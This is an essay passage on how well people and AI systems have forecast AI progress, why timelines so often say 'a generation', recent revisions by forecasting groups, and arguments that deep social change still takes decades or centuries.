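The benchmark errors look worse in percentage points than in years. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so a forecaster whose timing was off by nine months could be wrong by 54 points. Todd predicted roughly the right score, but for a date more than three years too late. An error of that size would matter much more to a company planning its next product than to someone trying to picture the world of 2050. But on open problems, the researchers were off by 28 years, about a generation, in forecasting an event less than two years away.

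In the last row of the table, which matters most for the near future, forecasters misjudged what AI could do but were right that the economy would carry on much as before. The main features of ordinary life therefore remained predictable over those two years, though that is far too short a time to tell us much about a generation.

Forecasters did better in other reviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use. Open Philanthropy found that people in an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Overall,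 their errors showed no clear bias in either direction.

### Bias or unpredictability

If forecasters always make the same mistake, they can correct it. Statisticians separate a forecaster's average squared error into the square of the average error and the scatter around that average. A forecaster who is 20, 25 and 30 points too low on three questions has an average error of 25, and adding 25 points to each forecast leaves errors of only 5, 0 and 5. If the forecaster is instead 25 points too low on one question and 25 too high on the next, there is no average error to remove, and the outcomes are much closer to truly unpredictable.

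Todd's account supports the first diagnosis. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or the old one would return, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

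People can also correct their overconfidence, at least in principle. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, many people's ranges didn't overlap, so at most half of them could be right. Both optimists and sceptics could have given much wider ranges, but didn't.

But forecasts of AI have not always been wrong in the same direction. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past forecasts partly in response to the view that the field had repeatedly promised too much. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examines a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and judges their predictions for 32 milestones about right overall. Planned Obsolescence found that language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Someone who had learned in 2016 to discount optimistic forecasts would have made worse predictions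 about 2022 as a result.

Forecasters as a group also didn't learn quickly from the recent surprises. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, that year. In September OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but this one followed several years of similar misses.

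The errors of 2022 to 2026 therefore look partly like a bias and partly like a change of era. Forecasters who extended the pre-2024 trend made forecasts that would have been reasonable in the era that had just ended. Adding a fixed correction now would work well if the faster trend continues, but the corrected forecasts will still be too low if progress accelerates again, and too high if it slows down. Step 4 is most convincing as the argument that a high rate of change is easy to extrapolate only while it stays constant, and feedback from AI is supposed to keep changing it.

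### AI as a forecaster

AI might also improve forecasts. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems and people predict real events. Some of its questions are about how a regularly updated figure, such as a share price, will change. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are usually about single events.

In October 2025 superforecasters still made more accurate predictions than AI. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mention that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* then put the remaining gap at 0.017 Brier points, with AI improving by about 0.015 a year. It extrapolated that AI would match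 superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI roughly matched superforecasters in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, built by the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the system about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also scored close enough to the superforecasters that the difference could be due to chance.

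The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so statisticians had to estimate how they would have done on the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, though they do better in teams, and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but both points are fair. *Not So Fast* also notes that one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

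In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 forecasters from ForecastBench beat the market price they had been given. After correction for the number of tests, none reliably did. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Since the superforecasters did not clearly beat the price, a system could match them on these questions by copying the price.

Metaculus has ten professional forecasters and many AI systems answer the same new questions, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of AI systems by 20 points per question on the site's scale. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by the summer of 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which is statistically meaningless. The four best individual forecasters were still people. In another Metaculus competition that August, AI systems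 held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the opinion he had held a year earlier, that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

AI that only matches human forecasters makes good forecasts much cheaper, so a small town or a charity can have hundreds of them, but they reach no further ahead than before. To predict further ahead, AI would have to do clearly better than people on questions about distant events. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. Either the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict about world events, in which case AI will level off near them, or AI will keep improving and become much better than they are.

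AI has already helped forecasters predict hurricanes further ahead. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. But hurricanes are a favourable case. Meteorologists have decades of detailed records to train a model on, the physics doesn't change, and forecasts don't affect a storm's path. It is harder to predict how smarter-than-human AI would change society, because people react to forecasts and there are no records of earlier societies that built such AI.

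Weather also shows how hard it would be for forecasting to keep up with faster change. Small errors in a weather forecast grow roughly exponentially. Suppose they double every two days, and today's forecasts become useless once their errors have grown 32-fold. That takes five doublings, or ten days. If the weather ran twice as fast, errors would double every day and forecasts would be useful for only five days. To make them useful for ten days again, the starting error would have to be 32 times smaller, because it would double five more times in that period. Nobody has shown that errors in forecasts about society grow this way, but if they do, a modest speedup in social change could cancel a very large improvement in forecasting.

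AI forecasters are also weakest on the questions that matter most for step 4, which are conditional ones such as how a law would affect crime if it passed. Policymakers need answers to these questions to prepare for rapid change. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on them about a year earlier, and that specialists think they are still behind the best people. Researchers are testing this ability with a computer game in which civilisations compete, because they can replay the same game with a single decision changed. Like people, AI forecasters have also kept underestimating AI progress, which is supposed to cause most of the coming change.

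AI forecasters' long-range forecasts will take years to test. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI forecaster that the company FutureSearch provided about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The AI's forecast runs to 2040.

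## Why forecasts of radical change so often say "a generation"

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected people to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Both quotations come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it doesn't measure how often forecasters are right. But people were already predicting AI within a generation sixty years ago, which is a reason to be suspicious of the same forecast now.

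The best-known forecasts do not all date the same event. The most recent come from two groups that revised their dates in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the new dates from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI progress. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

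| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | By 1985 | Up to 20 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity (more likely than not) | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence of any kind | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | 24 |
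| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity, a rupture in human history | 2045 | 40 |
| AI experts (Walsh's survey) | 2017 | Human-level AI (50% chance) | 2061 | 44 |
| AI researchers (Grace's survey) | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (50% chance) | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers (Grace's survey) | 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation (50% chance) | 2116 | 93 |
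| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (likely) | 2027 | About 1 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks (35–65% chance) | Before 2028 | About 1 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | About 2 |

Some of these events are much easier to reach than others. A computer can pass the Turing test by holding a typed conversation well enough to be mistaken for a person. Vinge would have counted people who had become more intelligent through biology or a close link to computers. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" only has to be good at AI research. It arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

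The wording of a question alone can move a forecast date by more than two generations. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, some participants answered a question about tasks and others a question about occupations. The two resulting dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

### Forecasts within the forecaster's lifetime

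Forecasters may often say "a generation" because they want to live to see the event. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She looked for everyone who had publicly predicted this and compared each man's predicted date with the year he would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the two matched in every case. Maes presented the result in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", but she never wrote it up and did not keep the data.

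Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor, turned the idea into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under this law, most favourable predictions about future technology are due to come true by the Maes-Garreau point, the latest date a prediction can come true in its maker's lifetime.

Kelly collected all the predictions he could find of the singularity, by which he meant the arrival of the first superhuman AI. In half of them, the predictor would live to see it. But Kelly assumed that everyone would live to 100, so a forty-year-old's prediction counted as within their lifetime if it was up to 60 years ahead. Half is also not a majority, and he did not test whether the dates cluster just before death, which was the striking part of Maes's result.

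Kelly also suggested a less selfish motive. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they expect whatever they can imagine to happen before they die. He concluded that a society's "official future" should begin at least one average lifespan away. If the far future is defined that way, it is always more than a generation away, regardless of progress in AI.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the lifetime effect on better data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI about as capable as a person. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death.

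A later analysis further weakens the evidence for the effect. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* excludes duplicates and doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. The predictor's age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait (r = −0.017). If people timed AI to arrive just before they died, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a seventy-year-old about 15.

### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

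Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Only about 13% would fall in that ten-year band if the predictions were spread evenly over the next 75 years.

In *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier report on the same data, Armstrong discussed the stereotype that forecasters choose 20 to 30 years so that they can raise an important issue but retire before anyone can prove them wrong. He had suspected that a shorter gap would be enough, since hardly anyone checks predictions and people only need time to forget them. A range of 15 to 25 years did fit the data better.

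Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that the experts knew nothing useful. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Kurzweil and Good, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

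Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% predicted that AI was 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups are small, but the people who answered "about a generation" seem to have been mainly those who had built their careers around the idea.

Those people were also more likely to publish a date. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. In the early 1970s, while Minsky was promising AI within a generation, most of the computer scientists in a survey by Donald Michie correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were also cautious, giving a 1% chance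 that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050.

Forecasters who keep saying a change is a generation away aren't necessarily doing so out of habit. Suppose AI depends on one missing idea, and each year there is a 3% chance that somebody has it. The median wait is then about 23 years, and if nobody has the idea this year, it will still be about 23 years next year. An honest forecaster would keep saying "about a generation" until somebody had the idea.

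### Whether the gap has shrunk

If a forecaster says "a generation" out of habit, the predicted change stays equally far away as the years pass, whereas a fixed date gets closer. Vinge knew that his own forecast might look like a habit, because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He mentioned the complaint and named actual years in response.

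Up to about 2012, the evidence was consistent with forecasters saying "a generation" out of habit. AI Impacts found that the gap between the year of a prediction and the date it predicted was similar for predictions made before and after 2000. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its gap was slightly positive, at 0.13. It would have been clearly negative if forecasters had been converging on a fixed date. This test was weak, though, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other.

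Since then, several forecasters have answered much the same question repeatedly. Grace's team surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Metaculus users have a running forecast for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* and If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* report what that forecast was in different years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the project's forecasters.

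| Forecaster | Year made → median date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (Turing test) | 2005 → 2029, 2024 → 2029 | 24, 5 |
| AI researchers (every task) | 2016 → 2061, 2022 → 2060, 2023 → 2047 | 45, 38, 24 |
| Metaculus (AGI) | 2020 → about 2070, 2021 → 2049, 2022 → 2037, 2023 → 2033, 2026 → 2033 | 50, 28, 15, 10, 7 |
| Kokotajlo (AGI) | Early 2022 → 2029, early 2024 → 2027, February 2025 → 2028 | 7, 3, 3 |

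The gap has shrunk in every row. Kurzweil's shrank because he kept the same date. The AI researchers barely changed their date between 2016 and 2022, then moved it 13 years earlier in a single year. On Metaculus the date came 37 years closer in six years. A fixed habit of saying "twenty years" can't explain these changes, because it would have kept the gap constant.

The dates have not always moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus median rose by two years in the year to February 2026, so the gap grew. Kokotajlo's dates also slipped by more than a year during 2025. In January he still expected AGI in 2027, but by the end of the year his median was late 2029 for an easier milestone, AI that could replace a company's software engineers.

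The gap could also shrink because forecasters share a mood, since they read the same news and each other's work. This has happened before. In 1970 a magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, when three years earlier he had said a generation. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but there was plenty of enthusiasm at the time, and no such machine followed.

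The main difference now is that forecasters have been able to check their shorter-range predictions. Todd found that most of the recent ones underestimated the pace of progress. Earlier checks were more balanced. Experts had predicted six of the 2016 survey milestones that Asterisk reviewed too early and six too late. The recent move to earlier dates therefore looks more like a response to surprising results than a return to the mood of 1970.

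### Why the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

The project became well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later.

At first, progress was slower than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. If the 65% pace had continued, the scenario's events would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecast dates only slightly, and even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave it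 only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR then investigated Anthropic and attributed most of the company's current speedup to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. By that estimate, the real world is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

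They estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's experimental taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gives February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

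The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on evidence from one company over about a year. If METR attributed too much of the speedup to AI, several of the dates would move together. The model also failed to predict the speedup, which is a reason to distrust its next predictions. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they think these are very unlikely to affect their main conclusions.

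The writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the change reasonable but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have moved their dates months earlier, because the AI companies were already describing their faster progress.

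### Whether "a generation" is now too long

A generation from 2026 ends between 2051 and 2056. Someone who accepts the argument about feedback and expects smarter-than-human AI by 2028, or by 2033 as the Metaculus forecasters do, can no longer call that event a generation away.

A forecast of "a generation" could still be right about when the far future begins, because that also depends on how fast the rest of the world changes once the AI exists. Suppose AI can do all AI research by 2028, and the world then needs a century's worth of progress to become unrecognisable. If unavoidable waiting takes up a tenth of the time each advance needs, the far future could begin in about 2038. If waiting takes up a quarter, it would begin no earlier than 2053, a generation from now. Someone who expects AI very early can therefore still forecast "a generation", but the reason is now that everything except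 AI changes slowly.

"A generation" may also be an average of two different expectations. Someone who gives a 60% chance that the far future begins in 10 years and a 40% chance that it begins in 60 has an average forecast of 30 years, though they don't expect it to begin around then. For planning a career or a pension, the two possibilities are more useful than the average.

### If 2027 or 2028 passes quietly

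The AI Futures Project's forecast is easier to test than most earlier ones because its first date is only a year away. A miss would be evidence against strong feedback, and the more confident the forecasters were, the stronger that evidence would be.

Suppose someone thinks strong and weak feedback are equally likely. If the feedback is strong, they expect a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and an 85% chance by the end of 2028. If it is weak, they put the chances at 5% and 10%. If 2027 ends without one, the probability of strong feedback falls from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. If 2028 also ends without one, it falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.90), or about 14%. The first miss would substantially weaken the argument, and a second would make it unlikely to be right, at least in the form that expects AI to take over research within months.

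Neither miss would be strong evidence against a forecast for the 2050s. Mowshowitz notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the timing of events, so a forecaster could be right about the mechanism and still be wrong about the date by several years. The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies did, an uneventful 2027 would be weak evidence of how strong the feedback was.

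Measurements of the speedup would be more informative than the date alone. If AI's contribution rises well above 1.7-fold during 2027, the loop is probably strengthening, even if the superhuman researcher is late. If it stays at 1.7, AI is very useful to researchers, but each improvement is not making the next one come faster. If forecasters say in 2029 that the event is two years away, and say so again in 2031, they will be back to predicting it at a fixed distance, with two years in place of a generation.

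## The case that deep change still takes centuries

People can believe that change is speeding up and still expect the far future to start centuries from now. In *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture he first gave in 1902, Wells (1913) held that the nineteenth century had changed human life more than the previous thousand years had, and that the twentieth would change it far more. He still thought humanity would need "a couple of hundred years", or perhaps a thousand, to organise itself as a world state. He compared that state to the brow of a hill, beyond which nobody could make out any detail.

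His two beliefs are compatible. If the rate of change has a constant doubling time, one century can bring more change than the previous ten combined only if the rate doubles about once a century or faster. If it doubles exactly once a century, a thousand years' worth of change at the starting rate takes about 300 years by the earlier formula for accumulated change, and a century's worth takes 76.

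### How far ahead the early futurists looked

Other writers took their timescales from astronomy and evolution. In "The Last Judgment" (1927), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane follows humanity for forty million years, until the Moon comes close enough to break up and wreck the Earth. He chose that span partly because he could imagine that much change. Forty million years ago our ancestors were something like monkeys, but 400 million years ago they were fish, and he could not picture a change that large happening again. In his story, by the year five million people have become contented, largely given up science and deliberately stopped evolving. By the year eight million they have landed two expeditions on the Moon, but neither crew could get home.

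Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species. Progress takes so long because civilisations keep collapsing and their successors need ages to recover. The first world state, for example, collapses when it runs out of fuel.

The physicist J. D. Bernal expected much faster change. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he predicted synthetic food, materials designed molecule by molecule, and permanent homes in space. He complained that even enlightened prophets "let their imagination stop in some static Utopia" although all the evidence pointed to acceleration. But he mostly predicted the order of events rather than their dates, because progress in each field affects the others and nobody can predict how fast any of them will go. He also noticed a long delay between discovery and use. Industry in 1929 still relied on discoveries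 from the early and middle nineteenth century, and had hardly begun to apply the physics of the previous 25 years. In a 1968 foreword, he admitted that energy supplies had grown far more than he had predicted.

In 1976 Herman Kahn, whose list of inventions for the year 2000 had been much too confident, published *The Next 200 Years* with William Brown and Leon Martel. The book describes a 400-year transition from the poor and thinly populated world of 1776 to one of about 15 billion people in 2176, with an average income of $20,000 in 1975 dollars. World output would grow about 55-fold between 1976 and 2176, or 2% a year. They expected growth to slow mainly because rich people would stop wanting so much more. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson looked ahead ten years, a hundred, a thousand and further, since different things change on each scale. He expected genetic engineering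 and life in space to split humanity into several species, but only on the longer time scales.

Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) includes a chart of inventions up to 2100. The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* calls some of its predictions spot-on and others "way out". A list of entries that tinerj posted on a pilots' forum gives 2080 as the date when machines become more intelligent than people, and Time's *Science Fiction* adds immortality by 2090. These dates were bold at the time, and *The Shape of the Future*, The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, called most other recent predictions "unaccountably timid".

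In an introduction reproduced by Arsov (2025) in *Quotes*, Clarke wrote that it made no difference to his inquiry whether something took ten years or ten thousand. But he thought that, at the current rate of progress, people would achieve any possible technical feat within a hundred years. He later expected AI sooner than that. Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* includes a timeline from 2001 in which AI reaches human level in 2020.

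| Forecast | Expected date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People reach the Moon but can't return (Haldane) | By the year 8,000,000 | They landed and returned in 1969 |
| A global library (Clarke) | 2005–2010 | The web, roughly on time |
| Fusion power (Clarke) | 1990 | No power station yet |
| Colonies on other planets (Clarke) | 2000 | None |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours (Clarke) | 2080 | It does in some kinds of work |
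| A world state (Wells) | About 2100 to 2900 | None |
| 15 billion people (Kahn) | 2176 | About 8.3 billion, and the UN expects a peak near 10.3 billion |

The errors go in both directions, so these books give little support to either side. Haldane and Stapledon used timescales that had nothing to do with engineering. A reviewer of the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth made a similar mistake in *Nature* in 1924, suggesting that people might carry out Oberth's scheme before the human race became extinct. People reached the Moon 45 years later. Clarke, writing at the start of the space race, made the opposite mistake and assumed that its pace would last.

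### Hanson's estimate for AI

There are two kinds of modern argument that the far future is still a long way off. One is that AI will arrive or spread slowly. The other is that much of the world will change slowly however good AI becomes.

Robin Hanson made the best-known estimate of the first kind. He distrusted forecasts of when AI would arrive, so he asked researchers about the past instead. He had some reason for his distrust, since over-promising is "a venerable and lucrative practice" (Treder, 2010, *Why Slow Matters*).

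From about 2012, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, and nearly all had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson thought the world might become unfamiliar sooner, because people might learn to copy human brains into computers within about a century.

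His method implies that AI should have covered another 3.5% to 7% of the distance from 2012 to 2026, for a total of at most 17% including the previous twenty years. Nobody can measure such percentages precisely, but 17% is far too low for mathematics, where AI has since solved a Millennium Problem, and too low for programming and translation. It may still be about right for some physical skills, such as repairing a stranger's plumbing.

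Hanson's estimate went wrong mainly because it assumed steady progress. Suppose AI had covered 7.5% of the distance in the twenty years to 2012. The rest would take about 247 years at the same speed, 42 years if the speed doubled every ten years, and 26 years if it doubled every five. The researchers he asked also judged their subfields separately, but much of the later progress came from training large neural networks on a great deal of data, a single method that worked in nearly all of those subfields. His sample was also small, perhaps a dozen people.

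### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a much stronger case for slow change, though they expect it to take decades rather than centuries. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that after a better model is invented, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work around them, and that each step can happen only so fast.

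New technology is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but when researchers tested it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. After that experience, a hospital will probably test the next program for longer, even if it is much better.

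Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from depending on it. They cite a 2024 survey that found about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption has continued since, but by late 2026 it still had not had a large effect on GDP or employment, which is what they would expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would become much better than trained people at forecasting world events. That prediction has also held up, since AI has so far only matched them. Their prediction about research looks weaker. They expected people to keep control of research and progress to remain gradual, but METR now attributes much of Anthropic's faster progress to AI.

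They have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect an intelligence explosion. In November 2025, they and several members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement agreeing that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do everything people can do, as reliably as they can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. The case for slow diffusion therefore applies mainly to AI that still needs people to fill its gaps, and much of it will no longer apply if those gaps close by 2030.

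Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on views of history than on technical facts. That seems right, since Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends a lot on their choice to compare AI to electricity.

### Forty years to electrify a factory

Thomas Edison opened his power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David showed how slowly American factories and homes adopted electricity, and used this to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

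| Year | Factory machinery driven by electric motors | Homes with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | Under 5% | About 3% |
| About 1920 | About half | About 35% |
| About 1930 | About 80% | About 68% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built upwards and packed the machines closely together. The whole system turned even when only one machine was in use.

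At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch them off separately and put them in a light, single-storey building. Engineers had to learn how to design such a factory, and an owner with a sound building had good reason to wait until it wore out.

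Keeping old equipment can make sense even when new equipment is far more efficient. Suppose an old factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new one would cost $60 a day to run plus $50 a day to pay for the building. The owner saves $10 a day by keeping the old factory. If the new one cost only $30 a day to run, its total would be $80, and the owner should replace the old one at once. The more a new technology saves, the less existing equipment delays its adoption. Very capable AI could therefore spread faster than electricity did, because it would save employers much more.

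AI also needs no new wires into each building, and a company can give every employee access to a new model the day it is released. But managers still have to decide who checks the AI's work, who is responsible for its mistakes and which jobs to combine, and those decisions resemble the redesign of the factory floor.

Factories needed about forty years to electrify, close to the average lag that Comin and Hobijn found between an invention and its adoption by a country. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in 1930, and most got it after the government began subsidising rural lines. Roughly one person in twelve worldwide still has none, 144 years after the Pearl Street power station opened in 1882. The delay was therefore a generation or two in a leading country, and is well over a century for the whole world. But American life had already changed greatly by 1930, before most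 farms had electricity.

### What even very capable AI would have to wait for

The second version of the argument doesn't depend on how good AI is. "The Future Is Not Accelerating", an essay in University of Iowa Libraries' *The Slow Future!*, argues that futurists wrongly assume everything changes as quickly as microchips. It distinguishes the length of a human life from the much longer timescales of species and geology. People probably reached Australia by boat about 50,000 years ago, but sea travel began to transform civilisation only 500 years ago. Today's space probes may be like those first boats, and it may be thousands of years before space travel has a similar effect.

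The comparison shows that a first voyage can come long before anything useful follows from it. But the early sailors had no engineers or factories, and hardly anyone was trying to improve their boats, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long the wait will be, and particular delays are better evidence.

**Buildings and infrastructure.** About a fifth of the homes in England date from before 1919. If a country demolished 1% of its buildings every year, a fast rate for a rich country, 74% would still be standing after 30 years. Most of the streets of 2056 will therefore be ones that exist today, unless people begin to rebuild much faster.

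**Medicine.** A new drug usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. The Iowa essay applies this to ageing. Researchers have to understand the relevant genes, develop treatments, test them and deal with regulators and public opposition, so its author expects that our grandchildren might benefit but we won't. The essay's claim that nobody alive now will turn 200 for another eighty years or so is very safe, since the oldest living people are in their mid-110s.

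Researchers could find out within a year whether a treatment greatly reduced deaths. Suppose 10,000 people aged 75 take a drug that halves their risk of dying, and another 10,000 take a placebo. About 3% of people that age die each year, so after a year there would be roughly 300 deaths in the placebo group and 150 in the drug group, a difference far too large to be chance. But a trial that short could not show whether the drug caused harm after thirty years, or whether anyone could live to 150.

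**Institutions.** In his 1902 lecture, Wells complained that the past still governed people's spelling, coinage, and weights and measures. Britain did not adopt decimal coinage until 1971, Americans still buy petrol by the gallon, and English spelling is hardly any easier. The metric system was already a century old in 1902, so the delay was not due to the lack of a better design. People disliked the disruption or could not agree on when to change, and smarter machines would not necessarily help with either.

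Clarke came to a similar view about space. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and in 1999 he wrote that he had never imagined people would reach it and then abandon it. He thought the date of their return depended "on politics and economics as much as on technology".

The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. A spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to get there, and its first report would take another four years to reach Earth. That speed is about 150 times the record for any spacecraft. Crossing the galaxy at the same speed would take around a million years. If the far future begins when people live around many stars, it is at least centuries away.

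### How soon people themselves could change

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks human change unfolds over a long timescale, though we can forecast only a short way ahead. In an essay for Edge, he writes that medieval Europeans thought all of history lasted a few thousand years, yet they confidently worked on cathedrals that would take a century to finish because they expected their grandchildren to live much as they did. We know that billions of years lie ahead, but we cannot forecast as far ahead with confidence as they could. Rees does not think we can guess the lifestyles, social structures or population of a century from now.

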